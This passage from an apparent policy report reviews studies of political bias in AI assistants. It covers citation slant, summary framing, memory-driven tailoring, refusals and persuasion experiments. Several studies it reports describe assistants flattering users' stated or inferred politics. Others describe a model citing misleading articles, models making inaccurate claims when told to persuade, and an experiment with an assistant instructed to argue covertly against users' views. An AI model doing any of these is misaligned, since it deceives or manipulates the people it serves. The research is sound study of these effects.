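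Hagar then gave six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same ten results for each question: three articles from left-leaning outlets, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. A simple score measures the balance of the first three articles that an answer cites:

balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) ÷ articles cited, up to three

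The score runs from −1 to 1. Even with a balanced set to choose from, all six models leaned left, from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A score of −0.36 means roughly one more left-leaning than right-leaning article in each answer, while −0.10 means one more in about every three answers. The experiment cannot rule out that the left-leaning articles simply answered the questions better. The Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles and the GPT models about three, so the GPT models excluded many more.

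AI assistants change articles when they summarise them. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had the browsers Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet summarise 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets. On average, the source article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something that the article did not confirm. Edge was the most accurate, at 88.3%, and Chrome the least, at 76.6%. None of the browsers was significantly more accurate for outlets of one political leaning than for another.

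The summaries were also calmer and less slanted than the articles. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got a less biased summary, and summaries of neutral articles were nearly always neutral. The summaries toned down 56% of angry articles and added anger to only 2% of the others. If hostility matters more than one-sidedness, as the feed experiments suggest, the loss of anger could be the more important change. But Xia and colleagues compared only the texts, not readers' reactions to them.

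This softening was uneven. The browsers neutralised 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the two figures were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. Anti-Republican articles outnumbered pro-Republican ones by about five to one in the original sample. At these rates, the ratio would rise to 6.6 to one among the summaries, leaving aside neutral articles that gained a slant. Xia and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how the original articles expressed praise and hostility, rather than a preference built into the software.

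A company can also change the framing with a single hidden instruction. In X's "Explain this post" feature, its assistant, Grok, comments on what a user is reading. In *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) recreated the feature and found that Grok was more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights. They removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to an instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". That instruction does not mention abortion, so a reader would have had trouble predicting its effect.

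Assistants also help people write about politics. When Wachter and colleagues asked models from several companies to improve social media posts, the models changed the posts' positions, even when instructed to preserve the meaning. They tended to push posts towards gun control, feminism and legal marijuana, and away from atheism and the death penalty. In simulations using real network data from X and Facebook, these small changes accumulated and shifted opinion across the network. The simulations depend on assumptions about how much people influence each other, but the editing bias was measured in real models. It could affect people who never use an assistant, because they would see the edited posts in their feeds.

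### The same question with three memories

Suppose a user asks three copies of an AI assistant whether fraud is likely to affect the outcome of the 2026 midterms, one of Hagar's five questions. The first copy has no memory of the user, the second has a note that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, and the third has a note that the user identifies as a Republican. Each copy answers five times from the same ten search results. The table shows whether the first three articles cited in each answer came from left-leaning (L), centrist (C) or right-leaning (R) outlets, with the balance score in brackets. The citations are invented for this example, but the averages are close to Hagar's results.

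| Attempt | No memory | Houseplant | Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L C R (0) | C L R (0) | L C R (0) |
| 2 | L L C (−0.67) | L C C (−0.33) | L R C (0) |
| 3 | C L R (0) | L R C (0) | C L R (0) |
| 4 | L C C (−0.33) | L L C (−0.67) | L C C (−0.33) |
| 5 | R C L (0) | C R L (0) | R C L (0) |
| Average | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

The Republican note changes one answer in five, replacing a left-leaning article with a right-leaning one. Hagar included the houseplant note to check that any effect came from a note's content and not just its presence. The houseplant note changes several answers but leaves the average the same. Assistants' answers vary between attempts, so someone who compared only the second attempts might mistake this variation for a rightward shift caused by the houseplant note.

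The full experiment had ten conditions: no memory, the houseplant note and eight other notes. Each of the six models answered each question ten times in every condition, making 3,000 answers. The Republican note moved the balance score to the right by 0.125. The equivalent Democrat note moved it to the left by 0.035, too little to distinguish from zero. The models' answers already leaned left without any memory, so they may have had less room to move further in that direction. The houseplant note had no detectable effect. Notes that the user was a college professor or an estate agent, occupations whose members lean towards opposite parties, made no clear difference.

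A stated taste in news had a much larger effect. When the note named an outlet that the user liked to read, that outlet was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources, whether it was left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Many people would want an assistant to remember their favourite newspaper. But if it applies a preference stated once to every political question, it repeats the selective exposure that balance rules are meant to counteract.

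Another note combined distrust of the mainstream media with an interest in theories about the integrity of the midterms. It moved citations to the right by 0.123, about as much as the Republican note, and made models 6.3 points more likely to cite the misleading article. The second effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such articles in 54% of its answers with the note and 24% without it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no increase, and the three OpenAI models never cited them. A model can cite a false article to rebut it, so these figures do not show how often the answers endorsed the false claims.

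Hagar's effects may be smaller than those in commercial products because the search results were the same in every condition, so the notes could not influence the search. Or they may be larger, because each note was the only thing the model knew about the user and came immediately before the question. In a real product, a remark about politics might be one of dozens of stored facts.

### What assistants learn from ordinary use

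Commercial assistants do not remember everything that users tell them. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) opened new ChatGPT accounts and tried to get ChatGPT to remember political views. They repeated a set of simple opinions up to ten times, and ChatGPT stored none of them. It saved a note about abortion only after eight messages of discussion, but then stored support for gun control and diversity programmes at the first mention.

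The notes then affected answers to questions on other subjects. An account with Republican views received more answers that mentioned the economy and local matters, while one with Democratic views received more about democracy and global matters. This was a small qualitative comparison using eight questions and an older model, GPT-4o, so it shows that the notes can change answers on other subjects but not how often they do.

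Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real people's chat histories. For two weeks, 38 American students took their usual requests to a chatbot, making about 90 each on average. Two models then explained policies on ten political topics, once with a student's history and once without it. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own views.

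Having the history made no significant difference by itself. Explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views, and the shift was about a quarter to half a point. GPT 4.1 Mini described students' politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. These results fit Zu's finding that few users express political opinions. Someone who asks mainly about coursework and recipes may reveal too little about their politics for an assistant to adapt to.

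The same researchers found larger effects on personal advice. They measured how often a model found no fault with the person asking when members of an online forum had judged that person to be in the wrong. Adding a short profile drawn from the student's history raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4, but had no significant effect on GPT 5.1. Models that flatter users about their own behaviour may not do the same on politics, but the GPT 5.1 result shows that a model can use a profile without becoming more agreeable.

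In PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models stored notes about a user's beliefs or attributes, then asked questions that called for an objective answer. The median model gave an inappropriately agreeable answer on 97% of the samples. However, the researchers had used an automated search to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and only 40 of the 200 samples concerned ideology. The figure shows that current safeguards are easy to defeat, but not how often ordinary users get flattering answers about politics.

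### Party labels and stated opinions

Models' political answers change much more when users state their politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave multiple-choice survey questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and recorded whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents. When the models had no information about the person asking, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan questions.

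When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, this share fell to 14–43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. It rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, and hardly changed when the user claimed to be a university researcher. Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left, based on the distance between the models' answers and the public's.

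A model that already agrees with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move left, so the eightfold difference does not mean that models' tendency to please Republicans is eight times as strong. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models seemed to treat an anonymous questioner as someone on the left. When asked which answer an anonymous questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a self-declared progressive. Models' reports about their own reasoning are unreliable, but these fit the pattern of the answers.

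A user's party label and opinion can affect the same model in different ways. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the two with a two-by-two design in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. Thirteen models commented on news items about 450 political dilemmas. The models received no information about the user, a description of a political type such as "Committed Conservatives", a first-person opinion with no label, or both the description and the opinion. Other models then scored each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

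All 13 models moved towards the views they associated with a label, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The models that responded most to labels tended to respond least to opinions. For Kimi-K2.5, the gap between the effects of right-wing and left-wing labels was 15.8 points, but the model moved slightly away from users' stated opinions. A test that used only stated opinions would have made it look resistant to sycophancy. Llama-3.3-70B showed the opposite pattern, with a gap of 4.6 points for labels and 10.3 for opinions.

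A user's political label and stated opinions together moved the models less than the sum of their separate effects. When the two conflicted, some models followed the label. Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost seven points to the right for a committed conservative who had just made a left-wing argument, which means they were responding to a stereotype of the user instead of the user's argument.

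The other models used as judges also checked the responses for signs of bias. They flagged 9% of responses for leaving out one side's facts when there was no information about the user, 20% when there was a label, 28% when there was an opinion and 39% when there were both. Adaptation to a label alone is therefore harder to spot, because the response moves towards one side but usually still appears balanced.

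These effects are probably larger than most users would experience. Fu and colleagues described a user's background to the models and told them they were writing for that user, which practically invites a tailored response. The scores also came from other models and correlated only moderately with human ratings, at 0.63. But each test involved a single response, and a long conversation could give an assistant more chances to adapt.

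### Whom an assistant answers

Some assistants refuse to answer some users but not others. Timoneda tested six systems in 7,500 conversations that resembled ordinary chat. In the abortion conversations, a scripted user with one of five political identities talked about the subject for several messages, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The table shows how often each system refused and the range of its average answers across the five identities. On Timoneda's scale, 0 means a total ban on abortion and 10 means no legal restriction.

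| System | Answers refused | Range of average positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers to most identities |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone. It told liberal users that abortion should be legal in almost all cases and gave strongly conservative users a compromise. Grok gave strongly conservative users an answer close to a total ban and strongly liberal users one near the middle. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, but in 5% or fewer of its answers to anyone else. The positions it gave strongly conservative users were mixed and did not consistently match their views.

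Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it describes both sides without endorsing either, which supporters of a balance rule might consider the best possible response. A conversation that ends in a refusal can still be unbalanced overall. DeepSeek declined most of the direct questions about abortion, but it had already leaned towards the user's views earlier in the conversation. Its replies to the last opinion that users expressed averaged 6.91 for strong liberals and 2.92 for strong conservatives.

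The results were different on other subjects. All six systems condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it. Four gave almost identical answers about climate change to sceptics and believers. Of the other two, Gemma took no position in almost half of its answers to sceptics, while Grok answered them but took their side about a quarter of the time. Every system tended to agree with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda concludes that the systems hold back on politics because of company policy, not because they are unable to adapt.

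In most cases this adaptation did not spread to new subjects. After the questions about abortion, users asked about gun control for the first time. Only Grok's answers followed the political identity the user had revealed while discussing abortion.

### Moderate answers and tailored answers

The main evidence that assistants pull people towards the centre comes from journalism. Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026) compared chatbots' answers about policy and society with those of tens of thousands of Americans. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) reports that the Americans' answers came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey.

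Burn-Murdoch found that every chatbot tested steered conversations away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled them towards the centre-right, which meant a nudge to the right for most people but towards the middle for hardline conservatives. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left. He reports that this held after he allowed for sycophancy and for differences in which chatbots each party's supporters used. A critique in UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" as social science. Even if the method is sound, the analysis measures the content of the chatbots' answers, not whether they change readers' minds.

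Tailored answers can still be more moderate than the people who receive them. If a strong liberal stands at 10 on Timoneda's abortion scale and a strong conservative at 0, they are 10 points apart. GPT-5.5's average answers ranged from 8.40 for liberals to 4.82 for strong conservatives, a gap of less than 4 points, so GPT tailors its answers but would still pull both users towards the middle. DeepSeek's answers, when it gave any, were about 8 points apart, which would leave the two users nearly as divided as before.

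Törnberg and Schimmel's results show a similar mixture. On a political questionnaire scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5's average score moved from −1.07 to +0.47 when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. This was a large change, from the moderate left to the moderate right, but the model did not simply adopt the most conservative position available. An average can, however, hide extreme answers to individual questions.

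An update can also change whether moderation or tailoring dominates. Timoneda put the same abortion questions to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. The two versions had similar average scores, 5.10 and 4.72, with refusals counted as 5. But Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. Burn-Murdoch's analysis came out between the two tests, so its findings about Grok may no longer hold.

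Moderate answers could also fail to bring people's views closer together if each party's supporters chose a different assistant, as many do with cable news channels. A conservative who used only Grok and a liberal who used only GPT might both hear views less extreme than their own, but those views would still differ from one assistant to the other.

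## How AI assistants change political views

Researchers have tested AI's effect on political views in three ways. Some instruct a chatbot to argue for a position and measure how far people's views move. Others have people read an assistant's answer to a neutral question, to see whether any political lean in the answer affects them. A third group builds chatbots that speak for the other party, or that make one side's news easier for the other to accept. The persuasion experiments are the largest, but few people ask an assistant to change their mind, and a balance rule would probably not require assistants to try. The other experiments are closer to everyday use or to something a balance rule might require.

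### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model that tried to move them towards a set position, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

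On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained.

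The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the person's views and background added less than half a point.

Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the more persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. When a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Models seem to run out of accurate facts when they have to keep producing them. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make things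 up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," the psychologist David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), including Rand, had people talk briefly to chatbots about the candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian and 2025 Polish elections, and about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that the chatbots moved voters towards the candidate they liked less, and by more than political advertising typically does. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the facts the chatbots gave were less reliable when the chatbots supported right-wing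 positions.

Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, so they may have reacted differently than they would to an assistant they trusted to be neutral. People may be more wary of an assistant that seems to take sides. In an experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

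### When persuasion narrows the gap between parties

How a persuasive AI affects polarisation depends on who hears which argument. Suppose supporters of a Left party rate a tax cut at 30 out of 100 and supporters of a Right party rate it at 70. An argument against a person's view moves them 15 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues found, and an argument for that view moves them 5 points (an invented figure). After a month, 40% of each change remains.

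| What people hear | Left supporters | Right supporters | Gap | Gap after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Each side hears the other side's case | 45 | 55 | 10 | 28 |
| Everyone hears the case for the tax cut | 45 | 75 | 30 | 36 |
| Each side hears its own case | 25 | 75 | 50 | 44 |

An assistant that argued for the tax cut to everybody would be biased, but it would still narrow the gap between the parties' supporters, because people who disagreed with it would move further than people who agreed. This would happen only if both parties' supporters used the same assistant and believed it. If Left supporters switched to an assistant that opposed the cut, each side would hear only its own case and the gap would widen. An assistant that tailored its arguments to each user's politics would also widen the gap, even if nobody switched.

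The persuasion experiments mostly resemble the second row, because the largest effects come from chatbots arguing against what people already think. They show how far a conversation can move someone, but the researchers decided who heard which side. The experiments also measured opinions on issues and candidates, so the table covers ideological polarisation but not how people feel about the other party.

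### Answers that lean without instructions

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to everyday use in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. According to Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, a representative sample of 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two little-known events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests over the representation of ethnic minorities in universities. Some read the Wikipedia entries, and others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request. The participants then gave their views on strikes and on using school curricula to advance social justice, and the researchers scored those views from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

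People who had read Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and people who had read GPT-4o's summaries averaged 3.57. All the AI summaries were factually accurate, so the difference must have come from framing, tone and emphasis. The difference was small, and Karell thinks it depended on the events being obscure. He would expect no effect from summaries of the September 11 attacks or the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, because most people have already made up their minds about them.

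If everyone shifted a tenth of a point in the same direction, the two parties would remain as far apart as before. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o for deliberately slanted summaries, the liberal ones moved liberals, moderates and conservatives, while the conservative ones mainly moved people who already leaned conservative. An assistant that gave every user the conservative version would therefore widen the gap, and one that gave each side its preferred version would probably widen it further.

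Wikipedia is not a perfectly neutral standard, so this experiment cannot show what a balanced answer would have done. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a preliminary test that offers a better comparison. In July 2026, the researchers randomly gave the 4,423 users of a chatbot platform they had built one of two versions. When a user raised the subject of social media, one version argued that it was good for mental health, while the other gave roughly equal weight to benefits and harms. The researchers paid users to discuss the subject.

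On an index of five questions, users of the one-sided version ended up 0.17 SD more favourable to social media than users of the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero, after about nine weeks. Requiring balance could therefore change what people think about a subject, at least for some weeks. But social media's effect on mental health does not divide Americans by party as abortion does, and a one-week test with paid discussions is weak evidence about a subject on which people hear party arguments every day.

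### Chatbots that speak for the other party

An assistant can also play a member of the other party and answer questions about what its supporters think. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, which reports five studies with 3,960 American partisans. They first measured how much people wanted to avoid such a conversation. Participants chose between talking to the other side about immigration for three minutes and thinking about their own death for a varying amount of time. On average, they found three minutes with a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, and three minutes with an AI opponent as unpleasant as 5.1 minutes.

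In another study, Democrats talked for ten minutes about the environment with a chatbot playing a typical Republican. Afterwards they rated Republicans at 29 degrees on the feeling thermometer, compared with 17 degrees among Democrats who had discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot or played a video game. When the researchers repeated this with a new sample, the immediate effect was 0.46 SD, but a week later it was 0.05 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero. In the two samples combined, there was a small effect of 0.12 SD after a week.

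The conversations seem to have worked partly by correcting exaggerated beliefs about the other party, although the chatbots exaggerated too. On a five-point scale of concern for the environment when shopping, real Republicans averaged 3.7 and the Republican chatbot 3.1. Democrats had guessed even lower, so the chatbot still brought them closer to the truth. But people who already had an accurate picture of the other party could be misled by the same chatbot.

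Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested the effects of a chatbot's party and its opinion separately. In their study, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each picked a political issue, stated their position and discussed it with a chatbot in up to four exchanges. The chatbot spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The table compares three of the four groups with the fourth, whose chatbot shared their party and agreed with them. The gap is the difference between people's thermometer ratings of the two parties, and satisfaction is on a five-point scale.

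| Chatbot | Change in the gap | Main reason | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | Cooler towards own party | −0.80 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | Warmer towards the other party | −0.28 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | Warmer towards the other party | −0.71 |

People did not change their own positions on the issue, but those who met an agreeable opponent placed the two parties about 10 points closer together on a 100-point scale than the comparison group did. This resembles Levy's Facebook experiment, in which people became slightly less hostile without changing their opinions.

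The evidence is weakest for an opponent who disagrees, which is what a balance rule would usually supply. The 3.0-degree effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues considered only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. They suspect that some of the effect came from the chatbot's instruction to stay civil. The chatbot that shared a person's party but disagreed with them is close to Glaeser and Sunstein's surprising validator. It also did not persuade people about the issue, and it narrowed the gap mainly by making them like their own party less.

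The results are also harder to interpret because everyone in the comparison group talked to a chatbot that shared their party and their opinion, much like an assistant that flatters its user. That conversation may itself have widened the gap, so part of the apparent improvement in the other groups may only reflect the absence of flattery. The comparison is still useful for deciding whether assistants should tailor their answers. But at least four weeks later, the differences in feelings had disappeared in every group.

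Asking people to argue with an AI has produced mixed results. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans defended or attacked their own position on a political issue, either in a dialogue with a chatbot or in an essay. Hostility towards people who disagreed with them fell more among those who defended their own view against the chatbot than among those who argued the opposite case. Overall, the chatbots were no better than the essays at reducing this hostility, but only 58 people wrote essays, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for the chatbots.

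### Rewriting one side's news for the other

An assistant could rewrite partisan news so that the other side is more willing to read it, instead of adding an opposing voice. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tried this on opinion headlines from liberal media. In their first experiment, 179 Republicans read ten headlines from MSNBC, some in the original and some with the emotive words replaced by milder ones. The milder wording did not make them trust the headlines more, think them more complete or become more willing to consider the views expressed.

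In a second experiment, the AI changed each headline's framing as well as its wording. This time conservatives gave higher ratings on all three questions, and liberals did not react against the new versions. The contrast suggests that calmer language in AI news summaries may do little to win over readers from the other side if the framing stays the same. But conservatives' greater trust in the reframed headlines does not show that the gap between the parties narrowed. Feroz and Kunst measured reactions to headlines, and did not test whether people read the articles or came to feel differently about liberals.

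The study also had AI models play the participants. In the first experiment, the models responded to the milder wording, although the human participants had not. A company that used AI to check whether its answers reduced division could therefore wrongly conclude that a change had worked.

### Fact-checkers that people can choose

For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Language Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking bots on GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and MSNBC, and the other only right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each bot had instructions to answer from its side's perspective but had to cite independent fact-checkers or Reuters' fact-checking service where possible.

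Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, then rated each headline again after asking a bot about it. In one study, they used each of the two bots for four headlines. In the other, they saw examples of each bot's sources and chose one bot for all eight.

| | Researchers assigned both bots | Participants chose one bot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 412 | 293 |
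| Liberals who used the right-leaning bot | All | 11% |
| Conservatives who used the left-leaning bot | All | 36% |
| Change in trust when a bot correctly called a headline true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| Change in trust when a bot correctly called a headline false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Change in trust when a bot wrongly called a true headline false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| Change in trust when a bot wrongly called a false headline true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

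When people had to use the other side's bot, they mostly believed it. The main exception was that participants' trust in true but politically distant headlines rose less when they saw the bot as politically distant too. For false headlines, the bot's perceived politics made no difference. These results are more encouraging for a balance rule than partisans' stated distrust of the other side's media.

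When people could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot, only 11% of liberals chose the right-leaning one and 36% of conservatives chose the left-leaning one. Three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning one. Offering both bots would satisfy a law that required every company to provide both versions, but most liberals and conservatives would still not use the one they were expected to disagree with.

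The choice had only a small effect on what people believed, because the two bots usually reached the same verdict. The left-leaning bot classified true headlines correctly 88–91% of the time and the right-leaning one 80–86%. Liberals and conservatives began with similar trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press, but after correct verdicts from the bots they had chosen, conservatives trusted these headlines slightly less than liberals did. He and colleagues report no such difference in the study where everyone used both bots. They suggest that conservatives' distrust of fact-checking sites may partly explain the remaining partisan differences. However, the two studies used separate samples, so the contrast between them could also have arisen by chance.

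A bot of any political slant will often judge correctly whether a headline is true if it consults Reuters. Most political questions, such as whether to cut taxes, have no true-or-false answer. Two bots with different sources would probably disagree about these questions more often than about headlines, so the choice of bot would matter more.

### Eight weeks with an assistant

No published study appears to have followed people's ordinary use of an AI assistant over weeks and measured polarisation. The closest is the main experiment by Velez and colleagues, which lasted eight weeks but measured opinions about a single policy. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked personalised or ordinary models for advice on five consecutive days, but it studied how people seek advice and share information.

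For their main experiment, Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to the platform. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. In the first, the assistant had instructions to argue quietly against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, but at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the same assistant without these instructions, and at the end one of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. Participants could use the assistant for anything, and the researchers paid them $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

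Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers calculate that these effects would shift a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But people who did see the argument also changed little, by an estimated 0.068 SD, and those whose habits led to more such conversations were no more persuaded. Passing remarks contained a median of 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

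These users were also slightly more likely than others to call the assistant biased and to say it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Users might react the same way to an assistant that slipped opposing views into unrelated conversations to satisfy a balance rule.

In this experiment the assistant argued against whatever view the user held, which should bring supporters and opponents of basic income closer together. It moved opponents by 0.057 SD and supporters by 0.022 SD, so the gap would have narrowed by about 0.08 SD. If these estimates are right, two months of gentle contradiction reduced the disagreement only slightly, even though the researchers had picked basic income because they thought people's views on it would be easy to change.

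The result does not show that ordinary use is harmless. Everyone in the experiment used an assistant, so any effect of its usual lean or its habit of agreeing with people would have been the same in all three groups, and comparing them would not have revealed it. The assistant also had to steer conversations towards its subject, whereas people who encounter a lean in answers about elections have asked about elections and are paying attention. Such questions are rare, though. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found that about 0.5% of American conversations with its assistant Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly.

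### From one conversation to years of use

Small effects could add up over years if people kept meeting the same lean. How far they add up depends on how much of each effect survives until the next one. If every exposure moves a person by s and a share r of the accumulated change remains when the next exposure comes, the total eventually settles at

long-run shift = s ÷ (1 − r)

GPT-4o's history summaries made readers 0.10 points more liberal on a five-point scale. If the effect faded as fast as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, with 40% left after a month, someone who read one summary a month would end up about 0.17 points more liberal, which is hard to notice. Someone who read one a week would lose only about a fifth of the effect between readings and end up about 0.5 points more liberal, enough to take a moderate halfway to the next point on the scale.

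The formula assumes that the fiftieth summary has as much effect as the first, which is unlikely because people who know more about a subject are harder to persuade, and in the eight-week experiment additional conversations made no measurable difference. But a person who has relied on an assistant for years may trust it more than a participant trusts an unfamiliar chatbot. The calculation mainly shows that an effect measured once could amount to almost nothing or quite a lot, depending on how often people are exposed to it and how quickly it wears off, neither of which the experiments measured.

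Short experiments also leave out the choices people make when they use an assistant on their own. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that people would rather avoid the other side, and the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment were most satisfied with the chatbot that shared their party and agreed with them. Paid participants finish the conversation anyway, but ordinary users can end it, tell the assistant what they prefer or switch to a competitor. The experiments that narrowed the gap between the parties therefore probably overstate how much the same designs would narrow it in a product.

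AI assistants may also have lasting effects that a single conversation cannot reveal. On X, people who tried the algorithmic feed began to follow new accounts, which would have stayed in their feeds after they switched back. An assistant's memory could work similarly. A saved note about a user's favourite outlet, like those Hagar tested, could keep influencing which sources the assistant cites long after the effect of any argument in the original conversation has faded. No experiment has yet followed users to see whether this changes what they believe.

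## What a balance rule for feeds and AI assistants would have to specify

The fairness doctrine could be short because a station had one licence, one owner and one schedule that anyone within range could receive. Feeds and AI assistants have nothing equivalent, so a balance rule for them would have to specify whom it binds, which issues it covers, how much output to judge at once, who can complain, what the penalty is and which views must appear.

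### Whom the rule binds

Several parties shape an assistant's answer. One company trains the model, another may build it into a product and add hidden instructions, and users may add their own. A rule that covered only training would miss slants like the one Wachter and colleagues traced to a hidden instruction in X's "Explain this post" feature. If the rule instead covered only the company selling the product, a small firm could be liable for a slant it did not create and cannot remove.

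The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, has tried two ways of assigning duties among the firms that supply AI. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the GSA's June 2026 draft of a contract clause for AI gave separate duties to developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version makes a subcontractor's duties depend on whether it handles government data. The firm that signs the contract remains responsible for implementing the clause, much as a station was responsible for programmes it bought from others.

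Members of the public have no such contract, so a general rule would need another way to decide which company is responsible. Lawmakers could apply the rule to every assistant with more than a certain number of users. This would exempt a campaign group's chatbot, which nobody expects to be balanced. It would also miss models that people download and run on their own computers, whose answers no company sees.

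### Which issues it covers

FCC staff decided whether an issue was controversial only after somebody complained. For an AI assistant, software would have to decide before each answer. Even accurate software would make many mistakes, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. At the rate Zu found, a million conversations include about 39,000 political ones. Suppose the software correctly flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 35,100 political conversations and 9,610 others, so more than a fifth of the conversations it flagged for balance would not be political.

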